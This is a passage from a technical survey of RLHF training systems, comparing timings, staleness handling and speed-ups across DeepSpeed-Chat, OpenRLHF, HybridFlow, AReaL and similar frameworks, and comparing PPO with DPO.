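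Total compute also includes the runs a team makes before the one it keeps. Xiaoyi Li's comparison took roughly 235 GPU-hours for about 240 runs and their evaluation. It cost about $705, mostly because the models were small. Online methods on longer responses cost much more per attempt. A single 300-step PPO run by Li and colleagues took 388 GPU-hours on A100s, and their study of training stability covers 74 runs. At the same $3 rate, which is for H100s, that single run would cost about $1,160, though A100s usually rent for less. Their frozen critic reduces the run to 281 GPU-hours, but the training steps that produced the critic took 901. Those steps also produced the starting policy. If all 901 GPU-hours are attributed to the critic, it takes more than eight runs, each saving 107 GPU-hours, to make up for them.

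## Measured speed of systems that alternate generation and training

In a synchronous system, generation and training alternate. The policy stays fixed while it generates a batch of responses, and the next batch starts only after the update, so every response comes from the current version of the model. *WAR* (2026), which deals with training agents, adds that this order makes training more stable and runs easier to debug and reproduce. However, GPUs often sit idle waiting for one another, and most of the designs below are meant to reduce this idle time.

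### Time spent in each stage

A PPO step with a learned reward has four stages:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model, reference model and critic each process the finished responses.
3. The policy and critic train on the results.
4. The system passes the new policy weights to the software that will generate the next batch.

Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) reported in *DeepSpeed-Chat* that generation made up about 20% of the computation in their pipeline, but warned that it could take a large part of the time, even with answers of only 256 tokens. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) timed each stage in their own system in *OpenRLHF* and compared it with a tuned copy of DeepSpeed-Chat. Both systems trained Llama 2 models on 1,024 prompts, using 16 A800 GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter models and 32 for the 70-billion-parameter ones.

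| Stage | DeepSpeed-Chat, 7B | OpenRLHF, 7B | DeepSpeed-Chat, 70B | OpenRLHF, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 590 s (69%) | 263 s (56%) | 3,473 s (33%) | 2,253 s (50%) |
| Scoring and reference passes | 74 s (9%) | 33 s (7%) | 2,013 s (19%) | 323 s (7%) |
| Training | 126 s (15%) | 171 s (36%) | 3,763 s (36%) | 1,801 s (40%) |
| Weight transfer | 66 s (8%) | 4 s (1%) | 1,158 s (11%) | 112 s (2%) |
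| **Total** | 855 s | 471 s | 10,407 s | 4,489 s |

The DeepSpeed-Chat figures for generation and weight transfer may be partly estimates. Generation makes up exactly 90%, 88%, 80% and 75% of their total at the four model sizes tested, which suggests that Hu and colleagues measured the total and then split it between the two.

Other measurements vary even more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier estimates of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% for generation's share of a synchronous step. Its own measurements were 49% on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. Li and colleagues' PPO run on mathematics, described earlier, gave 31%. Generation probably takes a smaller share in ordinary chat tuning than in the survey's reasoning workloads, because responses are shorter and a reward model adds to the scoring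 time.

### Why one long response delays the whole batch

A synchronous update can't begin until the last response is complete. When one A100 generates 64 responses at once from the 7-billion-parameter model, each token in a response takes at least 7 milliseconds. At that speed, if 63 responses stop at 1,000 tokens and one runs to 8,000, the 63 finish after 7 seconds and the last one after 56. The average length is only about 1,100 tokens, but the GPU spends 49 of those 56 seconds on a single response. Running more copies of the model on more GPUs wouldn't finish that response any sooner, although splitting one copy across several GPUs can reduce the time per token.

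*TAILROLL* (2026) reports that APRIL, Kimi k1.5 and a feature of the training framework verl avoid waiting for slow responses by deferring unfinished ones to later steps. *TAILROLL*'s own method, designed for GRPO-style training, can stop a slow response once enough other responses to the same prompt have finished to estimate the group's average reward. Both approaches change what the policy learns from and affect long answers most.

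*TailSieve* (2026) instead changes where each response is generated. Prompts that produce long responses tend to do so again after the policy is updated, so the system uses a partial rollout to identify them and sends them to separate copies of the model. Across five models and two workloads, this was up to 1.67 times as fast as spreading requests evenly. Adding speculative decoding, in which the model checks several quickly drafted tokens in one pass, raised the speedup to 2.59 times. Routing happens before scoring, so it should also help with learned rewards if response lengths vary as much.

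*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes long responses as a major bottleneck and says that nearly all of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning now runs asynchronously.

### Shared or separate GPUs

DeepSpeed-Chat puts all four PPO models on the same GPUs and runs them in turn. Every GPU can work on every stage, but the models have to share memory. OpenRLHF's 2024 design puts the models on separate groups of GPUs and uses another group for generation. This leaves room for larger generation batches and lets the policy and critic train at the same time, but the GPUs that hold the critic, reward model and reference model are idle while the policy generates. NeMo-Aligner, another training framework, uses two groups, one for the policy and reference model and one for the critic and reward model.

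Hu and colleagues credit part of OpenRLHF's speed advantage over DeepSpeed-Chat to separate placement, but the two systems also use different generation software. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removed that difference by comparing all three layouts within one system. With four models of equal size, sharing was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs. On 96 or more, separating the models was sometimes faster, because the batch size was fixed and each GPU had too little work to justify the communication. For 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, the fastest layout assigned 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the critic and 16 to each of the other two models.

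Sharing GPUs also did well when the models differed greatly in size. With policy and reference models of 13 billion parameters each and critic and reward models of 70 billion each, it beat the alternatives by an average of 44.8% on up to 64 GPUs. Sharing was common practice by 2026, when *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* named verl (the open-source version of HybridFlow) and RLHFuse as mainstream systems that run every stage on one pool of GPUs.

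### Moving weights between training and generation

Training and generation work best with the model split differently, even on the same GPUs. Training needs far more memory, so a system may split a 7-billion-parameter policy across eight GPUs, but using that split for generation leaves the GPUs underused. Sheng and colleagues trained with an eight-way split on 16 GPUs and varied the split for generation. Compared with keeping the eight-way split, using two GPUs per copy of the model cut generation time by 60.3% at 7 billion parameters, and using four cut it by 36.4% at 13 billion. Using fewer GPUs per copy brought no further gain because each GPU then had to hold more of the key-value cache.

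Switching between the training and generation layouts is called resharding. Suppose each of four GPUs holds a quarter of the weights for training, and generation needs two complete copies, each split in half. HybridFlow places one copy on GPUs 1 and 3 and the other on GPUs 2 and 4. GPUs 1 and 2 both need the first half of the model, and each already holds one of the two quarters in that half, so each fetches only the other's quarter. GPUs 3 and 4 do the same with the second half. With 14 GB of weights, each GPU receives 3.5 GB and never holds more than 7 GB. DeepSpeed-Chat's method assembles all 14 GB on every GPU before dividing the weights again.

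A dedicated inference engine such as vLLM speeds up generation mainly by managing cache memory efficiently and starting a waiting response as soon as another finishes. But when the engine runs on its own GPUs, the trainer must send it new weights after every update. Sheng and colleagues say that this transfer can take up to 36.4% of a step's time for a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas the share is about 2.5% in Hu and colleagues' timings.

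The two sources may roughly agree on the transfer itself. HybridFlow cut transfer time by 78.2 seconds, or 89.1%, compared with OpenRLHF at this size, which implies that OpenRLHF needed about 88 seconds. Hu and colleagues measured 112 seconds. The transfer hardly mattered in their 75-minute step, but it would on a larger cluster with shorter steps.

In *ReaL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024) extended resharding to every model. Their system, released as ReaLHF, can give each task its own GPUs and its own way of splitting the model. On 64 GPUs there are more than $10^{16}$ possible plans for a PPO step, so the system profiles individual layers, estimates how long a plan would take and searches for a fast one. In their tests, the search found large improvements within 150 seconds. The search assumes that task times are predictable, and Mei and colleagues say its estimates can fail when response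 lengths vary widely.

### Controlling and overlapping the stages

A single program that directs every operation on every GPU is easy to read and change, but sending all those instructions takes time. Running a separate program on each GPU is faster, but the code for exchanging data between models is then scattered through all the programs, and a change to the algorithm can mean editing several of them. HybridFlow uses one controller for the exchanges between models and lets each model's GPUs coordinate their own work. Its control code for PPO is eight lines long, and Safe-RLHF, which adds a model that scores safety, needs five more lines.

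RLHFuse, described in *Optimizing RLHF Training for Large Language Models with Stage Fusion* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reduces waiting by splitting each stage into smaller tasks that can overlap. A finished response can go straight to the reward model while others are still being written, and small batches of policy and critic training fill gaps in each other's schedules. Besta and colleagues cite a speed gain of up to 3.7 times, but note that overlap raises peak memory because several stages are active at once.

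*OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts scoring even earlier. The reward model processes a response in chunks while the policy is still generating it, and outputs a score at the end. This leaves the PPO update unchanged. OPPO also starts a few more prompts than it needs, trains on the first responses to finish and carries the rest over to the next step. About 78% of requests finished without delay, 20% were one step late and just over 1% were two or three steps late. Some responses therefore contain text from more than one version of the policy, so OPPO is not strictly synchronous.

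OPPO adjusts the number of extra prompts during training, but the paper's equation and pseudocode contradict each other. When rewards are improving, the equation raises the number and the pseudocode lowers it. Anyone rebuilding the system from the paper would have to choose between them or check the code.

### Reported speed-ups

The table lists the results for five of these systems. The figures from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest, because both the systems and their baselines have changed since. All five used learned reward models, and OPPO was also tested on mathematics with a rule-based reward.

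| System | Source | GPUs | Policy size | Baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | Yao and colleagues | 8 A100s | Several sizes | Colossal-AI | 6–19× |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | Yao and colleagues | 8 A100s | Several sizes | Hugging Face with PyTorch | 1.4–10.5× |
| OpenRLHF | Hu and colleagues | 16–32 A800s | 7B–70B | Tuned DeepSpeed-Chat | 1.8–2.5× |
| HybridFlow | Sheng and colleagues | 8–128 A100s | 7B–70B | DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF, NeMo-Aligner | 1.53–20.57× |
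| ReaLHF | Mei and colleagues | 8–128 H100s | 7B–70B | DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF, NeMo-Aligner, verl | Up to 3.58× |
| OPPO | Yan and colleagues | 4–8 A100s, H200s or GH200s | 3B–7B | TRL | 1.8–2.8× |

HybridFlow's largest speedup, 20.57 times, was over a version of NeMo-Aligner that had no key-value cache for generation and spent up to 81.2% of its step generating. That speedup is due more to the slow baseline than to HybridFlow. Against OpenRLHF, with 7-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, HybridFlow was only 1.53 to 1.71 times as fast.

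OPPO's speedup depends just as much on the baseline. The main baseline is TRL, Hugging Face's training library, but in a separate test against verl, OPPO reduced the time per step from 125.4 seconds to 99.8, a 1.26× speedup. When Yan and colleagues added sequence parallelism to verl, which splits long sequences across GPUs, the speedup fell to 1.21×. *OpenRLHF* (2025), a later paper on that system, also reports modest speedups of 1.22× to 1.68× over what it calls state-of-the-art frameworks.

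The older results are also hard to reconcile. HybridFlow was on average 3.67 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF, which implies that OpenRLHF was only about 1.1 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. Hu and colleagues found it to be 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast. They offloaded optimiser state to main memory in both systems, whereas Sheng and colleagues turned offloading off for the HybridFlow comparison. That comparison used version 0.2.5 of OpenRLHF, and Mei and colleagues later tested version 0.4.2.

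Response length and model size differ too. Yao and colleagues trained on answers of 256 tokens, and their 13-billion-parameter example used a reward model with only 350 million parameters. In the HybridFlow tests, every response had exactly 1,024 tokens and, in the main comparison, all the models were the same size. Fixing the length was fair to baselines that couldn't start a waiting response when another finished, but it removed the delays that long responses cause. In tests by Mei and colleagues, the average gain from ReaLHF's plans over a standard layout rose from 54% to 81% when the context grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

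ReaLHF's speedup also depends on the algorithm. GRPO gained less than DPO or ReMax because generating responses in groups already kept the GPUs busy. ReMax has no critic but generates a second response for each prompt.

### Why speed-ups don't multiply

Speeding up one stage leaves the time for the others unchanged. Amdahl's law expresses this. If a stage takes a fraction $p$ of the step and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole step becomes

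$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. Suppose generation takes 70 seconds of a 100-second step and becomes three times as fast. It now takes 23.3 seconds, the other stages still take 30, and the step takes 53.3 seconds. The overall gain is 1.9 times. If generation had taken 49% of the step, as in the survey's first workload, the gain would be only 1.5.

If generation becomes three times as fast again, the step falls to 37.8 seconds, 2.6 times as fast as at the start. Multiplying the two gains of 1.9 would predict 3.5, which is impossible because even with instant generation the step would take 30 seconds, a gain of 3.3. Similarly, if the 2.59 in *TailSieve* refers to generation alone and generation takes 70% of the step, the whole step becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

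In Hu and colleagues' timings at 7 billion parameters, OpenRLHF generated 2.2 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, which by itself would have made the whole step 1.6 times as fast. Faster scoring and weight transfer saved another 102 seconds, but training took 45 seconds longer, so the whole step was 1.8 times as fast.

Speed-ups from two changes can nearly multiply when the changes remove different kinds of waiting. On a 7-billion-parameter model, OPPO's early scoring alone cut training time from 4,200 minutes to 3,500, and deferring slow responses alone cut it to 2,700. Multiplying these gains gives an expected speed-up of 1.87 times, and the two changes together achieved 1.83. At 3 billion parameters, the expected speed-up was 2.7 times and the measured one was 2.5. Yan and colleagues could check this because they tested both changes in the same system, but no comparable test supports multiplying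 speed-ups from different papers. Multiplying DeepSpeed-Chat's best gain over Hugging Face, HybridFlow's best over DeepSpeed-Chat and OPPO's over verl gives about 100, but none of these papers measured that combined speed-up.

### Speed and final quality

A faster step is useful only if the run still produces an equally good model, which most of these benchmarks don't test. Sheng and colleagues averaged tokens per second over five steps after a ten-step warm-up, counting both prompt and generated tokens. Mei and colleagues used 20 steps. PPO runs often last hundreds of steps, and response lengths can change during training, so a short test may miss later slowdowns as well as differences in quality.

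Mei and colleagues argue that measuring throughput is enough because their system keeps the same dependencies between tasks and so should learn in the same way. That is reasonable if every layout computes the same numbers, but different software can give slightly different token probabilities from the same weights. Hu and colleagues trained a complete model with OpenRLHF. Judged by GPT-4, it won against the supervised starting model on 63.5% of 160 prompts, with a standard error of 3.8 points. They didn't train a matching model with DeepSpeed-Chat, so the result shows that OpenRLHF can improve a model but doesn't show whether its speed reduces quality.

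Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence of the group because they measured the time needed to reach a given reward, which would reveal a system that ran faster but learned less per step. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a learned reward, OPPO reached a score of 4.17 in 2,300 minutes, compared with about 4,300 for TRL. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks was 72.95% for OPPO and 72.93% for TRL. Those benchmarks cover science questions, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics, so they are weak evidence of which model's answers people would prefer. For the comparison with verl, where OPPO's advantage is much smaller, the paper reports only the time per step.

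## Measured effects of generating and training at the same time

An asynchronous system keeps some GPUs generating responses while others update the policy. This removes most of the waiting in a synchronous run, but the policy then trains on responses generated by earlier versions of itself. A response's staleness is the number of updates between the version that generated it and the version training on it. Allowing more staleness lets generation and training overlap more, but makes the training signal less accurate.

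### How an asynchronous run works

A typical system has two pools of GPUs. The generation pool runs an inference engine such as vLLM. Each finished response goes to the reward model or answer checker and then into a buffer with its score. The training pool takes a batch from the buffer as soon as enough responses have accumulated, updates the policy and sends the new weights to the generation pool.

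Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, timed both arrangements on four GPUs, with one generating and three training. The task was school mathematics, and an answer check supplied the reward. Generating a batch took 12.2 seconds and training on it took 12.8. With these times rounded to 12 and 13 seconds, the first three batches would run as follows:

| Batch | Synchronous: generation | Synchronous: training | Asynchronous: generation | Asynchronous: training | Staleness when asynchronous |
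|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–12 s | 12–25 s | 0–12 s | 12–25 s | 0 |
| 2 | 25–37 s | 37–50 s | 12–24 s | 25–38 s | 1 |
| 3 | 50–62 s | 62–75 s | 25–37 s | 38–51 s | 1 |

In the synchronous run, each GPU pool is idle for about half of every 25-second step. In the asynchronous run, the training GPUs work continuously after the first batch, and the generation GPU is idle for one second in every 13.

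The measured gain was smaller. Step time fell from 25.5 seconds to 15.1, rather than to 13. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest this is because generation and training compete for Python's interpreter and because transferring weights interrupts both. If the work itself took as long as before, idle time and overhead fell from 50% of GPU time to 16%.

When responses are long, new weights arrive while many are still incomplete. *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stops generation, loads the new weights and recomputes the key-value cache before continuing each response. This raised generation throughput by 12% at 1.5 billion parameters and 17% at 7 billion, compared with waiting for the longest response to finish. ServiceNow's PipelineRL swaps the weights between tokens, and Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) reports a pause of a few milliseconds. In both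 systems, a response can begin under one version of the policy and finish under another. The system can still compute importance ratios if it stores each token's probability when generating it.

### Limiting staleness and correcting for it

The simplest remedy is a cap. AReaL refuses to start a new response unless

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + K,$$

where $N_r$ is the number of responses so far, including the new one, $B$ is the batch size, $i$ is the number of training steps completed and $K$ is the cap. With batches of 100, ten completed steps and a cap of 2, the system can start up to 1,300 responses. The last of them will go into the thirteenth batch, which trains when the policy is two steps newer. A cap of zero makes the system synchronous.

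PipelineRL labels each response with a policy version and drops responses that are too old by the time training reaches them. This wastes the computation used to generate them and could bias the data towards short responses, since long ones take more time to finish and are more likely to exceed the age limit.

Another option is to keep stale responses and change the objective. Suppose a token had probability 0.40 when an old version of the policy wrote it, and the current policy gives it 0.60. In ordinary PPO, the probability ratio is then 1.5, above the usual clipping limit of 1.2. If the token has a positive advantage, clipping removes its gradient. If it has a negative advantage, the full gradient pushes its probability down. Stale data can therefore move the policy back towards its old version but not further away from it.

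Fu and colleagues avoid this with a decoupled objective, which uses one policy to correct for where the data came from and another to limit the update:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}}\,\min\big(u_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(u_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big), \qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}$ is the policy that generated the token and $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$ is the policy at the start of the current training step. In the example, $u_t$ starts at 1 and clipping limits the token's probability to between 0.48 and 0.72, a range centred on the current policy's probability of 0.60. The factor 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 compensates for the old policy's lower probability of generating this token. To obtain $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$, the system has to recompute every token's probability in an extra forward pass, which takes $2NL$ operations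 per response.

These correction factors can become very uneven as data ages. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a few responses then dominate each GRPO or REINFORCE update. They track this with the effective sample size, usually defined as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ for weights $w$. If one response in a batch of eight has a weight of 10 and the other seven have 0.5, the effective sample size is about 1.8. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls.

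*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO can't compute an advantage until every response in a group is complete, so the finished responses go stale while the slowest one is still being generated.

*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation and training without any staleness. The trainer computes gradients for finished responses while others are still being generated, but updates the weights only after the whole batch is in. The longest response in each batch therefore still delays the update.

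### Staleness with learned rewards

Noukhovitch and colleagues varied staleness in a summarisation task with learned rewards, training Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on Reddit posts. In place of human judges, a separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the preference data and compared the final summaries with human-written ones. The policy generated $N$ mini-batches at a time, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 64, and trained on them in turn, so the last was $N-1$ updates old by the time it was used.

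PPO did best with fresh data, lost little at $N=2$ and got worse as $N$ grew. Runs on stale data lay on the same curve of win rate against KL divergence as runs on fresh data, which suggests that staleness slowed PPO down without changing the trade-off between win rate and KL. RLOO also got worse, even in a version adapted to stale data.

Online DPO, in which a reward model ranks two new responses to each prompt, tolerated stale data best. It was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. To check whether the second response explained this, Noukhovitch and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the better of two responses. That model did not tolerate stale data well, so the benefit may come from comparing the two responses. Larger policies tolerated stale data better, but larger reward models made no difference.

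They then ran truly asynchronous training, with responses one update old:

| Run | Reward | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Speed-up | Quality, synchronous | Quality, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, 8B chatbot | Learned | 213 min | 154 min | 1.38× | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| PPO, 8B chatbot | Learned | 507 min | 446 min | 1.14× | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| Online DPO, 1B mathematics | Answer check | 218 min | 129 min | 1.69× | 52.2% | 52.6% |

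Quality means test accuracy for mathematics and, for the chatbots, the win rate against human-written answers as judged by GPT-4o. GPT-4o, rather than people, also labelled the preference pairs used to train the chatbot's reward model. The main text gives times of 230 and 142 minutes for the Online DPO chatbot, a speed-up of 1.62 times, but the step timings in the appendix match the lower figure. A caption describes asynchronous PPO as 38% faster, but the times in the table make it 14% faster.

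The synchronous baseline was weak because it ran generation and training on separate GPUs, leaving each pool idle while the other worked. Each step of the mathematics task required about 51 GPU-seconds. A synchronous system that spread this work perfectly over all four GPUs would take about 12.7 seconds per step, compared with 15.1 for asynchronous training. Real systems that share GPUs lose time switching between generation and training, but they would still narrow the baseline's gap with asynchronous training. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous libraries would probably beat their setup.

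### Staleness with verifiable rewards

Fu and colleagues tested AReaL at a much larger scale, on 128 to 384 H800 GPUs. They trained reasoning models with PPO, basing rewards on answer checks for mathematics and unit tests for code. Three-quarters of the GPUs generated responses of up to about 32,000 tokens.

| Policy and task | verl | AReaL, synchronous | AReaL, asynchronous | Speed-up over verl | Score, synchronous and asynchronous AReaL |
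|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 33.6 h | 41.0 h | 14.8 h | 2.3× | 42.0, 42.2 |
| 7B, mathematics | 52.1 h | 57.7 h | 25.4 h | 2.1× | 63.0, 63.1 |
| 14B, code | 44.4 h | 48.8 h | 21.9 h | 2.0× | 56.7, 58.1 |
| 32B, code | 46.4 h | 51.1 h | 31.1 h | 1.5× | 61.2, 61.0 |

AReaL's headline speed-up of 2.77 times is for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The baseline is AReaL's own synchronous version, which was slower than verl at every model size.

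They also varied the staleness cap for the smallest model. The scores here are for the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

| Staleness cap | Tokens per second | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129,000 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 269,000 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 357,000 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 357,000 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 372,000 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 382,000 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| None | 397,000 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

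The decoupled objective kept the score within about a point of the synchronous run up to a staleness cap of 8. Fu and colleagues recommend a large cap for speed, but a cap of 2 already made training 2.8 times as fast as the synchronous version, and removing the cap added only another 11%. They also write that more staleness consistently made ordinary PPO worse, but its score at a cap of 4 is lower than at 8, at 16 or with no cap, both here and on three other mathematics benchmarks. One unstable run seems a likelier explanation than a real effect of that cap.

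AReaL counts staleness in training steps, each of which can contain several updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) count individual updates in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. To find out when plain GRPO fails, they left out all staleness corrections and trained Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on competition mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. They sent new weights to the generation GPUs every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table gives the update at which the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

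| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Stability depended on the product of the interval and the learning rate. Every run was stable when this product was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less, and every run collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate, and slower learning may offset some of the time that asynchrony saves.

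In unstable runs, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled that time. Rewards could rise until the collapse, so a short successful run is poor evidence that the settings are safe. At an interval of 32, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates once the learning rate was reduced to $8\times10^{-8}$.

The exact agreement between columns is partly due to rounding, because Song and colleagues record collapse only when they send out new weights. They ran most settings with one seed, although three seeds gave the same results for the larger Llama model at an interval of 32. Qwen3-8B, which they tested only at an interval of 16, took twice as many updates to collapse at each of the three higher learning rates.

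These limits don't transfer to other setups. Noukhovitch and colleagues' PPO runs, which used different models and a different algorithm and reward, started at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. At $N=2$, the product of $N$ and the learning rate was $6\times10^{-6}$, nearly twice the level at which the Llama runs collapsed, yet PPO did almost as well as with fresh data.

A different algorithm can also raise the limit on staleness. Huang and colleagues report stable training on responses 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an objective designed for old data matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code. Both results come mainly from tasks with checkable answers. Of the experiments here, only the summarisation runs varied staleness over a wide range under a learned reward. Those runs used small models and responses of at most 128 tokens.

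### Sixteen open-source libraries

In March 2026, Hugging Face compared how 16 libraries for asynchronous training coordinate processes, buffer responses, transfer weights, handle stale data, treat unfinished responses when new weights arrive, support LoRA and split training across GPUs.

The libraries largely share the same overall design, with separate pools of GPUs and a buffer between them. Eight of the 16 coordinate the pools with Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines, and most send weights using NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

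The libraries differ most in how they handle stale data. NeMo-RL, TorchForge and PipelineRL drop old responses, SkyRL caps staleness, and verl reweights stale responses in the loss. PRIME-RL combines all three approaches. Buffer sizes range from a single batch to unlimited. The timing of weight updates ranges from between tokens, in PipelineRL, to after the whole batch finishes, in several other libraries.

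LoRA makes some of these choices less important. A rank-32 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model is about 50 MB. Hugging Face estimates that sending it takes less than a millisecond, compared with 100–500 milliseconds for the full weights, so generation loses little time regardless of how the system pauses it.

Hugging Face made the comparison to guide the design of an asynchronous version of TRL, the library it maintains, which was then still synchronous. The comparison covers features and does not run the libraries on a common task, so it can't show which is fastest or trains the best model. It describes PipelineRL's mechanism but gives no measurements of speed-up or final model quality.

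Some details in Hugging Face's survey are also unreliable. It covers asynchronous libraries but lists ART as synchronous. The text counts eight libraries that can send the LoRA adapter alone, but the table lists ten. Hugging Face writes that AReaL lets unfinished responses run to completion before it loads new weights, but Fu and colleagues describe interrupting them. The code may have changed since their paper. The survey also omits OpenRLHF, and when a reader asked why, Hugging Face replied that the list was a first pass. The comparison is a good guide to the available designs, but the current code is worth checking before choosing a library.

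### When asynchrony is worth it

The case for generating and training at the same time is strongest when responses are long and vary in length. Hugging Face calculates that one H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3 minutes to generate 512 responses of 2,000 tokens each, and 45 minutes if each has 32,000 tokens. In an example in the *AReaL* conference slides, a single slow response stretches a synchronous batch from 10 minutes to two hours. Rewards that are slow to compute cause similar delays, for example when a judge model writes out its reasoning or code has to pass a long series of tests.

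The gain also tends to grow with the number of GPUs, because a synchronous system splits a fixed batch among them, leaving each GPU with a smaller and less efficient generation batch. Fu and colleagues found that AReaL's throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 512, while verl's usually did not. Lambert adds that asynchronous training could make it easier to use several data centres, because the system can send new weights less often. Song and colleagues' results suggest that a run that sends weights less often would need a lower learning rate without corrections.

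The speedup is smaller for ordinary chat tuning. Compared with a baseline that left GPUs idle, the 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained 1.38 times as fast with Online DPO and 1.14 times as fast with PPO. Generation and training are also hard to balance on small clusters. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, training on three took twice as long as generating on one, so the generation GPU was idle half the time. They used the idle time to generate four responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. The model reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as in the synchronous run, but it drifted further from its starting point.

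Asynchrony also makes a run harder to repeat, because the responses in each batch depend on which ones finish first, even with a fixed seed. Offline DPO avoids these problems because it generates nothing during training. For online methods, a one-batch overlap is a cautious starting point. In AReaL's tests, a staleness cap of 1 doubled throughput over its own synchronous version and left the score almost unchanged, even with ordinary PPO.

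## Controlled comparisons of PPO, DPO and online sampling

If offline DPO produced models as good as PPO's, teams could do without most of the infrastructure for generating responses during training. Four studies tested this in 2024 and ranked the methods differently. In two, PPO beat DPO, by a wide margin on programming and a narrow one on general benchmarks. In a third, DPO beat PPO on dialogue but lost to RLOO, a simpler online method. The fourth found that the same loss worked better online than offline. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how well each team tuned PPO and what it held constant.

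### The case for each side

DPO gets most of PPO's improvement in much less training time. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used both methods to tune Tülu 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many models scored by GPT-4. The average over six kinds of task was 56.8 before preference training, 61.0 after DPO and 62.2 after PPO, so DPO achieved 78% of PPO's gain. DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took three days, plus 10 hours to train the reward model.

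PPO can also fail in more ways than DPO. On Llama 3 8B, adding maths and coding prompts to PPO training cut the average score from 65.8 to 58.9, below the 61.3 the model scored before any preference training. With DPO, the model scored 64.1.

Online training lets the policy try responses outside the dataset and practise on prompts that have no labels. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on school maths prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on such problems rose from 46% to 62%. DPO would need labelled pairs for those prompts.

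There is a theoretical argument too, which Raheja and Pochhi credit to earlier work. It concerns how well the dataset covers the responses a policy might give:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]\le C,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the dataset's responses. To guarantee that DPO reaches the best policy, this bound must hold for every policy $\pi$. For online methods it need hold only for the best one. A policy that always gives the same answer has a ratio of $1/\mu$, so an answer that the dataset's writers produce once in a million attempts already requires $C$ to be a million. No real dataset meets the condition for every policy. DPO therefore lacks a guarantee, but the theorem doesn't predict how much worse it will do.

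Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO and PPO in a toy setting with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

### How tuning can reverse the ranking

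Xu and colleagues also trained CodeLlama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, using unit tests to provide the reward. They compared PPO with iterative DPO, in which the model generates its own programs and the tests sort them into pairs. The scores are the percentage of problems solved by at least one of five generated programs.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
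| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
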